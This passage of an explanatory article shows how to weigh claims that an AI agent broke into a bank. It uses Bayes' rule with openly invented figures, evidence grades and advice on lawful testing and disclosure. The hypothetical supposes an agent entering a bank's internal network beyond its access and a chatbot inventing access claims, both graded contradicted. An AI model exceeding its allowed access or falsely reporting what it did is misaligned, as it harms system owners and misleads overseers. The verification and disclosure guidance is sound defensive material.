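Claims cost much less to produce than to check. Stenberg's October slides include an estimate from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. The curl project avoids much of the work of reviewing proposed code changes by running about 200 automatic checks before a person looks at them. Someone who receives many claims of access could likewise ask for a transcript and a reference number before reading further.

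### How much should each piece of evidence count?

Bayes' rule, the method used to weigh the clues about the German wiki, also works here. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the weight of each new piece of evidence.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a security analyst has seen only the customer's post and thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the agent got into the bank's internal network.

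The screenshot is only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because a chatbot that had made the claim up could have produced the same message. The screenshot raises the odds that the claim is true to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

Now suppose the bank finds an internal sign-in that matches the transcript, and that such a log entry is 200 times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become

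$$\frac{2}{99} \times 200 = \frac{400}{99}, \qquad P = \frac{400}{400 + 99} \approx 80\%$$

The screenshot had added only one percentage point to the probability that the claim is true, while the log raised it from 2% to 80%. That still leaves a one in five chance that the claim is false, perhaps because an employee signed in at that moment, so a newspaper shouldn't report the break-in as fact.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which is usually a guess.

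| Starting probability | After the screenshot | After the bank's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 1% | 2% | 80% |
| 10% | 18% | 98% |

Two people could therefore read the same log and reasonably disagree. Another independent record would help more than arguing about the starting figure. If the AI company's own records also matched, and that match had a weight of 50, the three results would rise to about 95%, 99.5% and 99.95%.

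As with the wiki clues, the records have to be independent. If the "bank log" had come as a file from the customer who posted the screenshot, the probability would stay near 2%, because someone willing to fake the screenshot could fake the file too. The checker can test for independence by asking whether one mistake or one liar could have produced both records. Ten news articles that quote the same post are still one source, and so are a security dashboard and the log it takes its figures from.

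### Four grades

A grade is often more useful than a percentage, because it tells readers what kind of evidence exists without relying on invented weights.

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | Someone has made the claim, but there is nothing to check it against |
| Consistent | The agent had the necessary access and the full transcript fits, but every record comes from the agent or the person making the claim |
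| Corroborated | A record that neither of them could have written matches in time and detail, but another explanation is still plausible |
| Confirmed | Independent records from both sides match, someone has found the effect, and the checker has ruled out the other explanations |

A claim graded "unsupported" may still be true. If the records contradict a claim, the checker should report the contradiction instead of giving the claim the lowest grade. Sometimes there is too little evidence for a firm answer, and Kent and colleagues accept that no conclusion is possible yet as a proper result of an investigation.

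Each part of a claim needs its own grade. For the bank case, the results would be as follows.

| Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signed in to the customer's online account | Confirmed | The transcript and the bank's log match, and the sign-in came from the AI company's address |
| The agent's request led to a letter at the branch | Confirmed | The same reference number is in the transcript, in the bank's log and on the letter |
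| The agent operated the branch's printer | Contradicted | A clerk's account sent the job |
| The agent entered the bank's internal network | Contradicted | The complete transcript contains no such attempt, and the bank found no such sign-in |
| The agent ran on the model that the customer named | Consistent | The name appears in the customer's settings, but the AI company hasn't confirmed it |

An agent used the bank's website and a letter came out of the branch's printer, but the headline "AI breaks into bank and prints letter" would be wrong about both events.

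Grades can change as new records appear, so a published grade should be dated and list the evidence behind it. Kent and colleagues recommend keeping a detailed record of each step so another analyst can repeat the work.

### Testing and reporting within the law

People should test only systems that they own or have permission to test, even if a system is open or badly protected. Trying a password from a chatbot's transcript on the bank's staff page, even just to see whether it works, would itself be an attempted break-in.

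The tester should get written permission from someone with the authority to give it. The permission should list the systems, dates and allowed actions, and include a phone number for stopping the test. The agent's instructions should include these limits, and network controls should enforce them in case the agent ignores them. Without permission, the tester can build a small network with a dummy bank and an ordinary printer.

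A credible claim about someone else's system should go to its owner, preferably through the security contact on the owner's website. If the owner has no contact or doesn't reply, the national response team can help, such as CERT-In in India or CISA in the United States. A useful report contains:

- the exact claim, with the time and time zone
- the account, network addresses and reference numbers involved
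- the relevant part of the transcript, with its tool results
- the grade so far, and what the sender hasn't been able to check

The sender shouldn't try to collect more evidence from the system. Kent and colleagues note that even an organisation's own staff can alter evidence or alert an attacker by switching on extra logging after an incident.

It usually makes sense to do the easy checks before contacting anyone, because false reports take up the time of people who handle real ones. But if the transcript contains a working password, the owner needs to know immediately, whether or not the agent used it. A claim that is only "consistent" may also be worth sending to the owner early, before the logs expire.

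Reports of serious weaknesses should stay private until the owner has had time to fix them. After receiving about ten reports a day for several days in October, curl decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public and keep only high-severity and critical ones private, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. A project can make that choice about its own software, but someone who believes that an agent got into a bank should let the bank or the response team decide whether to publish technical details.
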